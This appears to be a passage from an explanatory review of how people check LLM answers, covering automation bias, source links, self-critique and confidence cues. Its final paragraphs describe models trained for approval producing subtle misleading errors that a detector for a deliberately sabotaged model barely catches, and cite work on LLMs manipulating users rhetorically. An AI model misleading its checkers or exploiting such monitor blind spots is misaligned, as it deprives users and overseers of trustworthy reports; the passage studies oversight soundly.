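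Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants. The 72 may therefore be the ones who tried to check GPT-4's output, which would mean only about 30% did.

Walsh does not report how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation after challenging it, so the study doesn't provide a miss rate. It does show a weakness in checking an answer by questioning the model that wrote it, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did. When asked to justify an answer, the model produces more text in favour of it, and extra length alone can raise people's confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues found in their experiment.

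These consultants used GPT-4, and the doctors in the 2025 trial saw errors that researchers had written into GPT-4o's advice. Neither experiment compared generations of models. To do that, researchers would need to give people several models' answers to the same questions, including each model's own mistakes, and keep the time limit and the frequency of errors the same. A second version could use each model's real error rate, and comparing the two versions would show how much less carefully people check when they see fewer mistakes.

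### Aids to human checking

Links to sources are the most familiar aid for catching errors. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when ChatGPT was wrong, people judged claims more accurately with Wikipedia passages than with ChatGPT's explanation. But people who had both did not do significantly better than those who had only the explanation, even though they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim. The experiment showed people the passages on screen, but chatbot users ordinarily have to click a link to see a source, and few people who get news from chatbots do so regularly.

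Another approach is to have a model argue against its own answer. When ChatGPT gave arguments for and against each claim, people did better where its ordinary explanation was wrong but worse where it was right, because ChatGPT could also argue convincingly for the wrong side. Based on the figures in the table above, showing both sides improves people's overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, their accuracy would fall from about 84% to 72%.

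General doubt, like random hedges, does more harm as models improve. Warnings are more useful when they appear mainly on doubtful answers, as with the wording matched to the model's confidence that Steyvers and colleagues tested.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more visible version with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. The doctors evaluated six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The rating and light were based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

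The trial tested the two cues together, so the lights may not account for all of the gain. The planted errors probably also made the lights look more reliable than they would be in practice. Other models may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted. But if several models learned the same misconception from similar training text, they could all give a wrong answer a green light.

This difference may matter, because in Wen's experiment an automatic detector that ranked the flawed programs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) did little better than chance on the errors of models trained for approval. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping human checkers, including work on model-written critiques, has not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors. Critiques that expose obvious mistakes might still fail on those people are most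 likely to miss.
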